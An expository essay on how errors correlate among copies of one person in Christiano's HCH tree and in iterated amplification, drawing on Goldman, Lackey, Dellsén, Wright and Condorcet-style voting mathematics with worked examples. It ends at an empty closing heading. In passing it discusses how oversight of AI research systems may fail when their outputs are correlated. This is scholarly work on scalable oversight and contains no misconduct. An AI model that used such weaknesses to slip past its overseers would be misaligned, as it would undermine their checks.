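# Correlated errors among copies of one human and among independent experts

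## What a tree of copies is, and how errors come to be shared

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined process in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in the same way. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems act as people intend, described it in a January 2016 post and republished the post in 2018 as *Humans Consulting HCH*. He presented HCH as the best way then available to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly the view a person would reach with enough time and help to think a question through.

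The idea fits poorly with some old advice about whom to consult. Philosophers in social epistemology, which studies how people gain knowledge from one another, value sources that differ, because someone with different training and information can notice a mistake that the first person would never notice alone. Copies of one person have the same training and habits of thought. If that person is wrong about something without knowing it, the copies may well be wrong about it too, and each will find the others' answers sensible.

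### From one person to a tree

Christiano's definition starts with a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Since each copy may ask several questions, the questions form a tree, with Hugh's original question at the top and sub-questions branching out below it, each answered by one copy.

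*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) works through the question of which of two designs for a city's public transit system is better. Suppose Hugh has to answer this question in an hour. That isn't enough time, so he splits it up. He asks one copy which design would be more useful, another which would cost less in total, and a third what could go wrong with each. The cost question is also too big, so the copy working on it asks other copies about construction, maintenance, and costs that never appear in a budget, such as the disruption while the streets are dug up. The copy working on construction asks what comparable projects have cost and how this one differs from them. Someone can look into those two questions and answer them directly.

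The answers then go back up the tree. The copy working on construction adjusts the price of the comparable projects and reports a figure, and the copy above adds that figure to the others and reports a total. At the top, Hugh has three short replies and has to decide how much reliability is worth in money and what risks a city should accept. Facts alone do not settle these questions, and Christiano and colleagues want the person's values to enter here, through how the person combines the parts.

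Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, pointed out that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the result is an endless chain of copies in which nobody does any work. The process ends if each copy answers the questions it can and splits only those it cannot. Christiano accepted that without some such rule, the definition does not determine a single answer, even for a given person. Several patterns of answers could be consistent with it, and some of them could be bad.

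The definition also leaves open which human is copied and how long each copy has to think. Rafael Harth, another commenter, writes these as subscripts on HCH, *h* for the human and *t* for the time. The choice of *h* affects every node. If the person is poor at accounts, the tree has that problem wherever a cost comes up, whereas an organisation that hires a poor accountant has it in its accounts department. The choice of *t* determines how small the pieces have to be and whether a copy can learn anything new in the time it has.

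A commenter asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could do if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could make about as much progress as going from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day is not even enough to become fluent in calculus. A tree of that size has 1,111,111,111 copies, which together do about three million years of work, but they are all copies of one person with the same education.

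Writers now call the 2016 version weak HCH, as *Epistemology of HCH* explains. In weak HCH, a copy receives a question, returns an answer and plays no further part. Strong HCH, which Christiano defined later, lets a copy ask the same helper follow-up questions and pass a reference to that helper on to others. Ought, a non-profit that studied how people can divide up hard thinking, describes in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* how such references ("pointers") let copies handle material too long for any of them to read. Strong HCH can therefore do more, but mistakes can also spread in more ways.

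### What people have run instead

Christiano and colleagues hope to approximate such a tree with trained AI models, using a method called iterated amplification. A person answers a question by putting sub-questions to several copies of a model and combining the replies, and the model then learns to imitate the answers of the whole team. At first the model's replies are random and the person does all the work. Once the model has learned the person's simple answers, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns to answer too, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the human with access to a model M "Amp(M)" and describes the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person, although it may not work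 through a tree internally. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* adds that every round of imitation has to succeed. An ideal tree could play perfect chess by exploring every possible game, but a model trained this way could not. Nobody has run a tree of human copies, since such copies do not exist and each would have to be paused while its helpers worked.

Existing experiments use substitutes for copies of one person. Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a hand-written algorithm and used puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network. Ought worked with real people. In the design it described in a 2018 talk, each user sees one question in an isolated workspace for perhaps fifteen minutes, and every sub-question goes to a different user. The speaker treated all these users as identical to keep the explanation simple, but immediately said that this was "obviously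 false".

A group of different people does not behave like copies of one person. When Ought later had people judge arguments one step at a time, they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, according to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*. Copies of a single participant would presumably have disagreed less, but their verdicts would have been no more accurate. So experiments with mixed groups can show whether a question splits well, but we learn little from them about what happens when every piece goes to the same mind. The nearest evidence on that comes from one person answering the same question twice, or from one language model run many times.

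### Two kinds of adviser, and the mistakes they make

Unlike Hugh, a city councillor facing the same transit decision might ask a civil engineer about construction, an economist about long-run costs, and a bus network operator from another city about both. She lacks the training to check their reasoning. But they learned their trades in different places and have seen different projects go wrong, so if the engineer and the bus operator separately reach similar cost estimates, she is somewhat reassured. Most people would be, though the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that such agreement counts as evidence only under certain conditions.

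Whether Hugh can take the same comfort from his copies depends on what sort of mistake they make. Consider a woman who often has to judge whether she has time to drive to an appointment. One morning she misreads the clock and wrongly says yes. That is a random error, because if she were asked afresh, she would probably read the clock correctly. She also never allows time for parking, which is a systematic error, because she will leave it out however often anyone asks. This does no harm on trips into the countryside, but trips to the town centre are her blind spot. Parking there takes a quarter of an hour, so she is wrong more often than right, and she does not notice because she blames the traffic each time.

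Suppose ten of her next hundred trips are to the town centre, and she misjudges all ten but gets the other ninety right. She is wrong 10% of the time. If she consulted someone else who was also wrong 10% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated to hers, both would be wrong on about one trip in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If she consulted a copy of herself, both would be wrong on the same ten trips. These are correlated errors, mistakes that occur together more often than the separate error rates would predict. The copy is as accurate as the unrelated adviser, but it can't warn her about her mistakes because it makes the same ones.

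A neighbour who always remembers the parking but underestimates country lanes could also be wrong on ten trips in the hundred, all in the countryside. She and the neighbour would disagree on twenty trips and never be wrong together. She would know to check whenever they disagreed, though not which of them was right. She never gets that signal from the copy.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models a human as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. If the person's errors are random, most of the probability is on the right answer and a little is scattered elsewhere, so asking enough times reveals the right answer. With a systematic error, most of the probability is on a wrong answer, and asking again adds apparent support for it. UK AISI's remedy for systematic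 error is to ask different questions.

The driver could do this by asking "How long did it take last time, from my front door to the waiting room?" instead of "Can I get there in thirty minutes?" The answer to the first question already includes parking, which she overlooks when she answers the second. A tree of copies produces new questions all the time, so a bad habit at one node need not spoil every answer. But someone has to think of the better question, and everyone in the tree is a copy of the same person.

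### Where shared mistakes come from

People can end up with the same wrong answer in several ways, and a remedy for one does not fix another. The simplest is copying. If the bus operator got the cost figure from the engineer, the councillor has heard one estimate twice. Advisers can also make the same error because they share evidence, even if they have no contact. Two doctors who never speak will both misdiagnose a patient if the laboratory sent them the same faulty blood test. Advisers can also share a way of reasoning. Two engineers who have separate data and don't know each other will both underestimate the cost of a tunnel if they learned the same bad rule of thumb.

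In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann formally distinguish four notions of independence between opinions. They argue that which one applies depends on the causal network through which people form their views, including the evidence they share and the ways they interact. The question of whether advisers were independent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what might have connected them.

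Putting copies in separate rooms partly prevents them from copying each other's answers. In Ought's design, a workspace receives only the question and the answers to the sub-questions its user asks, so two copies who both estimate the construction cost cannot see each other's figures. But answers still pass up the tree, and a copy that accepts a helper's figure without checking it has copied it. The follow-up messages in strong HCH add more channels between the rooms.

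Ought's 2018 talk goes further to save labour, proposing to store each response and reuse it whenever the same question comes up in the same context. Asking a second time would then return the stored answer, so even a random error, such as a misread clock, would become a shared one. A second copy can serve as a check only if it works through the question again.

The copies share some of their evidence, but not all of it. Hugh can give different documents to different copies, and Christiano and colleagues expect the person to look at only small parts of a long document at any one time. One copy could study tram lines in France while another reads about buses in Brazil, which would give them some separate evidence. But every copy starts with Hugh's memories. They have all read the same books and trust the same newspaper, and if Hugh once learned a false figure for the cost of a kilometre of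 track, they all learned it.

Copies of Hugh share his reasoning even when they are isolated from one another and given different documents. Each still finds convincing whatever Hugh finds convincing, and fails to ask whatever Hugh would fail to ask. Human experts trained in the same school can have this problem too, but only to some degree, whereas copies have it by definition. Using one mind at every node does have advantages, including that the copies have no rival aims.

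*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same worry about AI systems that do research. It argues that their outputs may be more correlated than those of human researchers because the systems share weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), data and training processes. The forum version of the paper says that existing methods for supervising such systems may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

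Hugh also has the problem of adding it up. Suppose a second copy, in its own room, works out the construction cost from scratch and comes within a few percent of his figure. A careless mistake in the first calculation now looks unlikely. But Hugh needs the figure to be right, because he wants to know whether the city can afford the project. How much more confident should the copy's agreement make him that it is?

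## The philosophical argument: when a second opinion counts as evidence

Hugh knows that his copy agrees with him about the cost of construction. To learn anything from that, he has to ask how likely the copy would have been to agree if he were wrong. If it would have agreed anyway, he learns nothing from its agreement.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, turned this thought into a precise condition. He considered a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot follow their arguments, and asked when it is reasonable for the novice to count how many other experts take each side.

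### The guru and his followers

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that intellectually "they are merely his clones". Since they hold the same opinions, they are exactly as reliable as he is. A rule that gave weight to every reliable opinion would therefore give weight to each follower, and the guru could make his views more credible by recruiting more followers. Goldman finds this flaw in a model by the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner, who give some weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person should not make it more credible to someone who knows that all four got it from the same source.

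To show where the counting goes wrong, Goldman uses a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing some evidence if a hypothesis H is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if H is false. The higher the ratio, the more the evidence favours H. Here H might be "the tram line will cost less than a billion", and the evidence is that an expert, X, believes it. Reading the bar as "given that", the ratio for one believer is:

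P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

Suppose X has an 80% chance of believing H if H is true and a 20% chance if H is false. X's belief is therefore four times as likely if H is true. A novice who started out thinking H as likely true as false should think it 80% likely after learning that X believes it.

Now a second expert, Y, also believes H. The probability that both believe it is the probability that X does, multiplied by the probability that Y does given that X does. The ratio for two believers is therefore the ratio for X multiplied by this one:

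P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A blind follower always agrees with X, whether X is right or wrong. Both probabilities of agreement are 1, so they cancel, and the novice is left with the same 4 as before. The probabilities also cancel if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same when X is right and when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X with respect to H. Y's opinion adds something only if Y is more likely to believe H when X believes it and it is true than when X believes it and it is false.

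Conditionally independent experts easily meet this condition. Y believes H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, whatever X has said. Y's agreement therefore multiplies the ratio by another 4, to 16, so the novice should now be 94% confident. With many real advisers, the ratio falls somewhere between the reflector's 4 and this 16.

The independence has to be conditional because good advisers often agree anyway. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of two students who each get five-sixths of their answers right. On yes-or-no questions they must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met, so frequent agreement doesn't prove that anyone copied.

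It follows that a small camp can outweigh a large one. A thousand reflectors of one expert are together worth 4, while two conditionally independent experts are worth 16. Goldman applies this to creationists and evolutionary scientists. He assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders, so even if they outnumbered the scientists, a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs would have no reason to side with them.

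The novice also needs some reason to think that the condition holds. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may presume one expert's opinion has no bearing on another's unless we have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often been influenced by the same third expert, even if they never influenced each other directly. Shared influence is a much stronger reason for caution about two copies of Hugh than about two strangers in one profession.

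### Why separate rooms are not enough

Goldman describes two ways Y's belief could meet his condition. Y might form it without relying on X at all, as when two people witness the same event from different places or run separate experiments. Or Y might listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and find that the objections fail. In both cases Y could have rejected H even though X had accepted it.

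Separate witnesses are useful because one may get right what the other got wrong. A copy working in its own room seems to follow the first route, since it never hears Hugh's figure, but it shares his habits of thought. If he never thinks about the water pipes under the street, both estimates will leave out the cost of moving them.

Barnett isolates this point with an example about sexing chickens. Two methods are each right 90% of the time. Dawn uses method A, which relies on how the bird moves its head, and millions of other people use method B, which relies on how it struts. Dawn judges a passing chicken female, and the millions judge it male. If nobody can ever misapply either method, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because the disagreement is only between two equally reliable methods. Without Dawn's judgment, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the bird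 is male, whether one person or a million people used method B.

Even if the users of method B have never met and each discovered the method alone, they count as one opinion, because anyone who knows what one of them concluded knows what the rest concluded. So the causal separation that Goldman offers as a route to independence doesn't guarantee it, and what matters is whether his inequality holds.

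Barnett's proviso that nobody misapplies the method is important here because Hugh does misapply his. The chicken-sexers make only systematic errors, but a person also makes random ones. Suppose that Hugh believes a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If all his mistakes are random, a copy's mistakes are independent of his, and its agreement raises the ratio to 16. If they are all systematic, the copy is a non-discriminating reflector and the ratio stays at 4.

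A mixture of shared and independent errors is more realistic. Suppose Hugh's blind spots cover a tenth of all claims, true and false alike, and he gets every one of those wrong. On the rest, he slips at random one time in nine, so his overall error rate is still 20%. When H is false, he and his copy will both believe it about 11% of the time: 10% from the blind spots and 1% from both slipping at once. When H is true, both will believe it about 71% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 6.4. Hugh was 80% confident on his own, and the copy's agreement raises that to 86%. Agreement from a conditionally independent adviser with the same error rate would have raised it to 94%.

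With these invented figures, a third copy's agreement does not help. When two copies agree on something false, the cause is nearly always a blind spot, which the third copy shares, so it is certain to agree. When the two are right, the third still has a one-in-nine chance of disagreeing because of a slip. Its agreement is therefore slightly more likely when they are wrong, and the ratio drops from 6.4 to about 6.2.

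Goldman's other route is to check X's reasons. A copy of Hugh can read his calculation and may well find a misplaced decimal point. But Goldman requires the checker to consider objections that X never considered, and a copy of X is unlikely to think of them. It might do so with more time than Hugh had, or with a document he has not read, but it will probably miss the problem with the water pipes.

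Since Goldman defines a reflector with respect to a particular hypothesis, the same copy can be excellent at checking Hugh's arithmetic but useless for finding what he left out. Hugh can't tell which sort of question he is asking, because he does not notice his own blind spots, so he has to average over both possibilities, as the calculation above did. Goldman saw a similar difficulty in human professions. If a whole discipline shares a bias, the senior members who vouch for everyone else's competence share it too, and an outsider will struggle to tell how much weight to give their support.

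### Followers who use their judgement

Some philosophers think Goldman was too quick to dismiss the opinions of followers. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) rejects what he calls the non-independence principle, that an opinion which depends wholly on another adds nothing to it. He argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, and he defends, with qualifications, giving weight to how many experts hold a view.

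Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the dispute in Portuguese, that Goldman assumes the probability of H stays the same when the novice learns that the follower believes it too. For Coady, these probabilities measure how strongly it is rational to believe something given the available evidence, and the follower's choice of whom to follow can itself be evidence. His example is a weather forecast. The people who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about the weather but a good deal about the meteorologist's record. If sensible people who know that record trust it, a newcomer has more reason to trust the forecast.

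This can matter, as an example shows. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be competent, and right 90% of the time, or guessing, and right half the time. For someone who can't tell which, she has a 70% chance of being right, so her forecast has a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3. Her neighbour has never looked at the sky, but he knows her record and repeats her forecasts only if she is competent. When he repeats one, it is therefore 90% likely to be right, and the ratio rises to 0.9 to 0.1, or 9.

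Coady is right, then, that a person who gets an opinion entirely from someone else can still add support for it. But the example is consistent with Goldman's condition. True forecasts come more often from competent forecasters, so from the newcomer's point of view the neighbour is more likely to repeat a forecast when it is true (64%) than when it is false (17%), which makes him a discriminating reflector. To someone who already knew that the forecaster was competent, the neighbour would be a non-discriminating reflector, and his agreement would add no support.

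In a similar case, Barnett separates the follower's judgement of the source from the follower's agreement with it. Chad satisfies himself that Beth is good at logic, then plans to copy her answers in a logic exam. Even if he misses the exam, his favourable opinion of Beth is a reason to trust her answers. Once we know that opinion, learning that he copied her answers gives us no further reason to trust them.

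A copy of Hugh can add little to Hugh's own judgment of himself, because it has the same gaps in its knowledge of his record and makes the same excuses for it. If Hugh thinks he is better at estimating costs than he is, the copy will sincerely agree.

Jennifer Lackey goes further than Coady. In a 2013 paper, she argued that there is no good definition of dependence under which dependent opinions are worthless, at least among epistemic peers, meaning people with equally good evidence and judgement. In her view, a follower's opinion adds evidence if the follower relies on the source autonomously, watching for signs that it is unreliable and comparing its claims with what they already believe. Followers who simply parrot the source add nothing, but Lackey thinks we can explain this without any principle about dependence, because anyone who would repeat a patently false claim is irrational and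 so is not a peer.

Goldman's ratio supports her view of autonomous followers. In one of Barnett's variations, Chad copies Beth's answer and then checks it, with a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. If Beth's answer alone has a ratio of 4, and Chad never changes a correct answer, his agreement doubles the ratio to 8. If his checking never changes any answer, the ratio stays at 4. A copy of Hugh that checks his work could catch some of his slips but none of the mistakes caused by his blind spots, in which case its agreement would be evidence only that he hadn't slipped.

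Lackey's account of parrots is harder to accept. Barnett points out that people can be peers in accuracy without being peers in rationality. A parrot is exactly as accurate as its source, so anyone who measures peers by accuracy still needs a principle about dependence to explain why the parrot's opinion doesn't count. The users of method B are a harder case for Lackey because they are peers in both senses. Each has good evidence for the method and applies it perfectly, yet millions of their opinions together carry only as much weight as one.

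Copies of Hugh are much more like the chicken-sexers than like parrots. Each does its own careful work, and they may all be rational. Alves and Posselt report that Lackey defines a belief as completely dependent on a source when it rests entirely on that source. A copy's estimate does not rest on Hugh's estimate at all, so the two are not dependent by this definition. A test based only on whose word a belief rests on will miss the kind of dependence that copies have.

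Alves and Posselt also describe Lackey's case for counting opinions that are only partly dependent. Two experts read the same new book and both come to believe what it claims. Because each used some expertise in reading it, a novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears from either alone. This is plausible if one reader might have spotted a flaw that the other missed. If both readers are copies of Hugh, the second reading protects mainly against lapses of attention in the first.

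Barnett replaces Lackey's notion with one based on prediction. One person's belief depends completely on another's if, before hearing either, we could be certain what the first would say given what the second said. This definition covers both parrots and chicken-sexers. Hugh could also use it as a test by asking himself, before opening the copy's reply, how sure he is of what is in it.

An opinion can be unpredictable without being valuable, however, as one of Barnett's cases shows. Chad rolls a die before each answer. If he rolls a six, he writes the opposite of Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies hers. Nobody can be sure that he will agree with her, and he is right more often than not, but his answers add no evidence for anyone who has seen hers. He agrees with her five times in six whether she is right or wrong, which makes him one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors. The same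 is true of a copy that passes a helper's answer up the tree and occasionally garbles it.

In Barnett's other case, Dawn asks three friends who have worked independently and adopts the most common answer. She may be more reliable than any of them, but if we already have their three answers, hers adds no further evidence. A copy that reports the most common answer among its helpers is also summarizing, and Hugh would count the same opinions twice if he treated its answer as a further vote.

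### A disputed proof

Goldman's condition specifies when one further opinion helps, but it doesn't establish that groups of independent experts are generally more trustworthy than dependent ones. Dellsén tried to prove a claim of this kind in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020). He calls experts autonomous about a claim to the extent that other people's acceptance of it does not directly influence their own. Autonomous experts may listen to one another's arguments if they assess them for themselves.

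Dellsén accepts that experts can take their colleagues' views into account in some of what they believe. A doctor giving a second opinion can set the first diagnosis aside and report what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if she privately gives the first doctor's view some weight. This benefits the patient, who learns more if the two diagnoses match. Dellsén does not claim that autonomy makes the expert more accurate, since an expert who trusts equally good colleagues will be right at least as often as one who does not.

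Dellsén measures dependence by dividing the probability that all the experts accept H by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. He then compares a more autonomous group with a more dependent one. He assumes that each expert is as likely to accept H as a counterpart in the other group, and that the two groups are equally likely to agree on H if H is true.

The proof needs only a few lines. If the individuals are equally inclined to accept H, the more dependent group will agree on it more often. By assumption, it does not agree more often when H is true. All its extra agreement must therefore come when H is false, so its consensus is a worse guide to the truth. (Dellsén explains in a footnote that he could not have taken this result from Condorcet's well-known theorem about majority votes, which concerns the size of a group and not how autonomous its members are.)

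Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the algebra but objects to the second thing Dellsén holds equal. Dellsén presents it as ensuring that neither group knows more than the other. Wright argues that if that were all it did, it should be just as fair to assume that the two groups are equally likely to agree on H when H is false. But that assumption reverses the result, because the dependent group's extra agreement must then occur when H is true, which makes its consensus stronger evidence for H.

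The table gives this calculation for pairs of experts, using the same figures as before. Each expert accepts H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and H is as likely to be true as false. The last row is for Hugh and his copy, who have the mixture of slips and blind spots described earlier.

| Pair | Both accept H when it is true | Both accept H when it is false | Both accept H overall | Chance that H is true if both accept it |
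|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent experts | 64% | 4% | 34% | 94% |
| Dependent experts, on Dellsén's assumption | 64% | 16% | 40% | 80% |
| Dependent experts, on the reverse assumption | 76% | 4% | 40% | 95% |
| Hugh and a copy | 71% | 11% | 41% | 86% |

The two pairs in the middle rows are equally dependent by Dellsén's measure, and their members are equally accurate. Yet agreement in one pair is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, while agreement in the other is slightly stronger evidence. We therefore cannot tell from the degree of dependence which case we are in.

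Dellsén anticipated that critics might find his assumption unrealistic, so he offered a weaker one. It allows the dependent group to be more likely than the other group to agree on truths, as long as this difference is smaller than the difference in dependence between the groups. Wright answers that this has the same fault, since it amounts to assuming that the dependent group's extra agreement is disproportionately on falsehoods. Dellsén also told Wright that his comparison applies only where both groups have already agreed, so any help dependence gives in reaching agreement is irrelevant. Wright replies that swapping the assumptions still reverses the result in those cases.

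Dependence can help in realistic cases as well as in mathematical examples. Wright describes two experts, Iris and Jill, who know different things. Neither can rule out every alternative to H on her own. Each uses facts the other already knows to show her why an alternative must be false, so both end up accepting H. Their opinions are now dependent, and they agree on a truth that neither would have reached alone.

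Copies in separate rooms do not get this benefit. In the table, Hugh and his copy agree about seven percentage points more often than the independent experts do, both when H is true and when it is false. They share their successes as fully as their failures, but their dependence still makes their agreement weaker evidence. The rise from 64% to 71% when H is true is proportionally small, while the rise from 4% to 11% when H is false nearly triples the rate of false agreement. Dellsén's conclusion therefore holds for copies in this example, although his assumption does not.

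Copies also show the difference between autonomy and independence more clearly than any committee could. Wright objects that Dellsén equates the two, when people who think for themselves can still have correlated opinions. A copy alone in a room is fully autonomous by Dellsén's definition, because no one else's acceptance of H has influenced it, but its opinions are about as dependent on Hugh's as a careful person's could be.

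### What different viewpoints add

Dellsén was inspired by William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science who thought a theory was especially well supported when very different kinds of facts all pointed to it. Whewell called this consilience. Wright thinks Dellsén kept the idea that the sources should be separate but lost the idea that they should differ. He writes that consulting ten identical experts who each decided autonomously would be "more akin to checking the same evidence ten times". He grants in a footnote that checking again may reveal errors, but says that this is not the same as consilience. The arithmetic for Hugh likewise shows that a second look catches slips.

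Wright's own argument for independence rests on a claim about how groups reason, which he calls critical triangulation. Other things being equal, a group that examines a hypothesis from a wider range of relevant critical viewpoints is less likely to accept it in error, because someone is more likely to notice its flaws. Autonomy helps a group use the viewpoints it already has. If Iris accepts H merely because Jill does, nobody raises the objections that only Iris could have raised. But autonomy can't add viewpoints that nobody in the group has. Wright notes that two experts with the same training from the same teachers will probably see things in much the same way, however freely they decide.

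He therefore values groups whose members have different skills and knowledge. If a group had to judge how a policy will affect long-term unemployment, he would expect a macroeconomist at the US Federal Reserve, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist to agree on a wrong answer less often than three Federal Reserve macroeconomists would. He admits that such comparisons can be difficult, because three macroeconomists who trained at different universities and use different models might cover the question just as well.

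Critical triangulation is the claim that a varied group will agree on something false less often. This is weaker than the result Dellsén wanted, because a varied group may also agree less often overall. A committee that never agreed would never agree on anything false, but there would be no agreement to use as evidence. A varied group's agreement is better evidence only if variety reduces false agreement proportionally more than it reduces agreement overall. Wright thinks this is plausible if the added members are real experts, whose viewpoints track the truth better than average. He does not claim to have proved it, and he accepts that other mechanisms may have the opposite effect.

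When the added viewpoint does track the truth, it can make up for considerable inaccuracy. Suppose Hugh has made his own estimate and can consult either his copy or the bus operator from another city. The copy is wrong 20% of the time and the operator 30%, but her mistakes are conditionally independent of Hugh's. The copy's agreement would raise Hugh's ratio from 4 to 6.4, while the operator's would raise it to 9.3, so she is the better person to ask.

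## The mathematics of voting when errors are correlated

In the example of Hugh's cost estimate, a copy's agreement raised his confidence from 80% to 86%, and a third copy's agreement added nothing. But a tree can hold any number of copies, and people often assume that a large enough group will get the right answer even if its members are unreliable. They usually base this on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785.

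### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is more than a half, and the voters' errors are independent. As the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties), the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

If three people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. Multiplying the probabilities this way requires independence. If the second person tends to be wrong whenever the first is, the chance that both are wrong is higher than 0.2 × 0.2, and the rest of the calculation no longer holds either.

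Large groups also need independence, because the share of correct votes settles close to p when individual errors cancel out, and errors that everyone makes together do not cancel. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate what the theorem implies for 100,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time. Their majority would be right with probability 0.99999999987. Dietrich and Spiekermann find this so implausible that they think one of the theorem's premises must be wrong, and they blame independence.

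Their example is a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists never communicate, but the same bank balance sheets could mislead them all, as the faulty blood test misled the two doctors.

We can recover independence by holding the shared influences fixed. Among economists who have all seen the same misleading balance sheets, one person's error doesn't help us predict another's. But the theorem then requires each economist to be right more often than not even when the balance sheets are misleading, which is usually false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Holding more influences fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it less plausible that voters are competent in every case.

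### When accuracy varies by question

Let q be the probability that Hugh answers a given question correctly if someone asks him afresh. Copies of Hugh who work separately on that question each have the same q, and their random slips are independent, so Condorcet's theorem applies to them one question at a time. The majority vote of a large number of copies will almost certainly be right if q is above a half and wrong if q is below a half, meaning that the question lies in one of Hugh's blind spots.

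As the number of copies grows, the accuracy of their majority approaches the share of questions on which one copy is right more often than not. (Questions on which a copy is right exactly half the time count as half.) Dietrich and Spiekermann prove this for any group whose members all have the same accuracy on each question. If their economists found 80% of problems easy, meaning each economist was more likely to be right than wrong, and 20% difficult, the panel's accuracy would approach 80% as more economists joined.

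Suppose Hugh is right 95% of the time on 80% of questions, and 20% of the time on the rest, which are his blind spot. His overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%. A majority of three copies is right 99.3% of the time on the easier questions but only 10.4% of the time in the blind spot, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.993 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 81.5%. The table compares the copies with independent people who are each right 80% of the time on every question.

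| Number of voters | Majority of copies is right | Majority of independent people is right | All copies are wrong | All independent people are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 81.5% | 89.6% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 94.2% | 6.6% | 0.03% |
| 9 | 80.4% | 98.0% | 2.7% | 0.00005% |
| Limit | 80.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Adding two copies of Hugh raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but adding many more removes that gain. The limit equals his own accuracy only because of the figures in this example. A very large group of copies corrects all his errors on the easier questions, which adds 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 percentage points. It also outvotes every copy that happens to be right in the blind spot, which subtracts 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 points.

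The rise and fall come from the different speeds at which the gains and losses arrive. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives an exact formula for the effect of two more votes. On a question where each vote is right with probability q, going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the majority's accuracy by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × (q(1 − q))ⁿ⁺¹ × (2q − 1)

Here C(2n + 1, n + 1) is the number of ways to choose n + 1 of the 2n + 1 votes. The last factor is positive if q is above a half and negative if it is below. The middle factor shrinks as votes are added, and it shrinks faster when q is near 0 or 1. Hugh's slips on the easier questions are so rare that three votes remove nearly all of them. In the blind spot his copies are less consistent, so the majority keeps getting worse for longer. From one vote to three, the easier questions add 3.4 percentage points and the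 blind spot subtracts 1.9. From three to five, the easier questions add 0.5 points and the blind spot subtracts 0.9.

The effect of adding a few votes can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of adding many. Liu describes a population of questions on which one vote is right 75% of the time. Accuracy rises to 79% with five votes, then falls towards 70% as more are added. In another population where one vote is also right 75% of the time, accuracy dips until there are five votes and eventually climbs to 79%.

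A large group can do much worse than one of its members. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of all problems are easy, with each voter right 99% of the time, and half are difficult, with each voter right 49% of the time. One voter is right 74% of the time overall, but a majority vote of a huge group is right only 50% of the time, because each voter's slight tendency to err on difficult problems makes the majority almost certain to be wrong on them.

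They prove that adding voters never lowers accuracy if a voter is 60% accurate on at least as many questions as he is 40% accurate, 95% accurate on at least as many as he is 5% accurate, and so on for every pair that adds up to 100%. Hugh fails this test because he is right 20% of the time on some questions but 80% of the time on none. He would pass if he were right 95% of the time on five-sixths of questions and 5% of the time on the rest. He would still be right 80% of the time overall. Three copies would be right 82.9% of the time, and accuracy would approach 83.3% as more were added, so copies after the first few would hardly help.

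When a question has more than two possible answers, wrong votes can split. Suppose a copy gives the right answer 40% of the time. If it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, a large group will choose that wrong answer. If it instead gives two different wrong answers 30% of the time each, the right answer will get the most votes. Liu's analysis shows that a voter's accuracy is not enough to predict the result here. Hugh's copies would do better if his mistakes were scattered, but a habit such as forgetting the water pipes makes every estimate wrong in the same direction.

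### What the copies' agreement is worth

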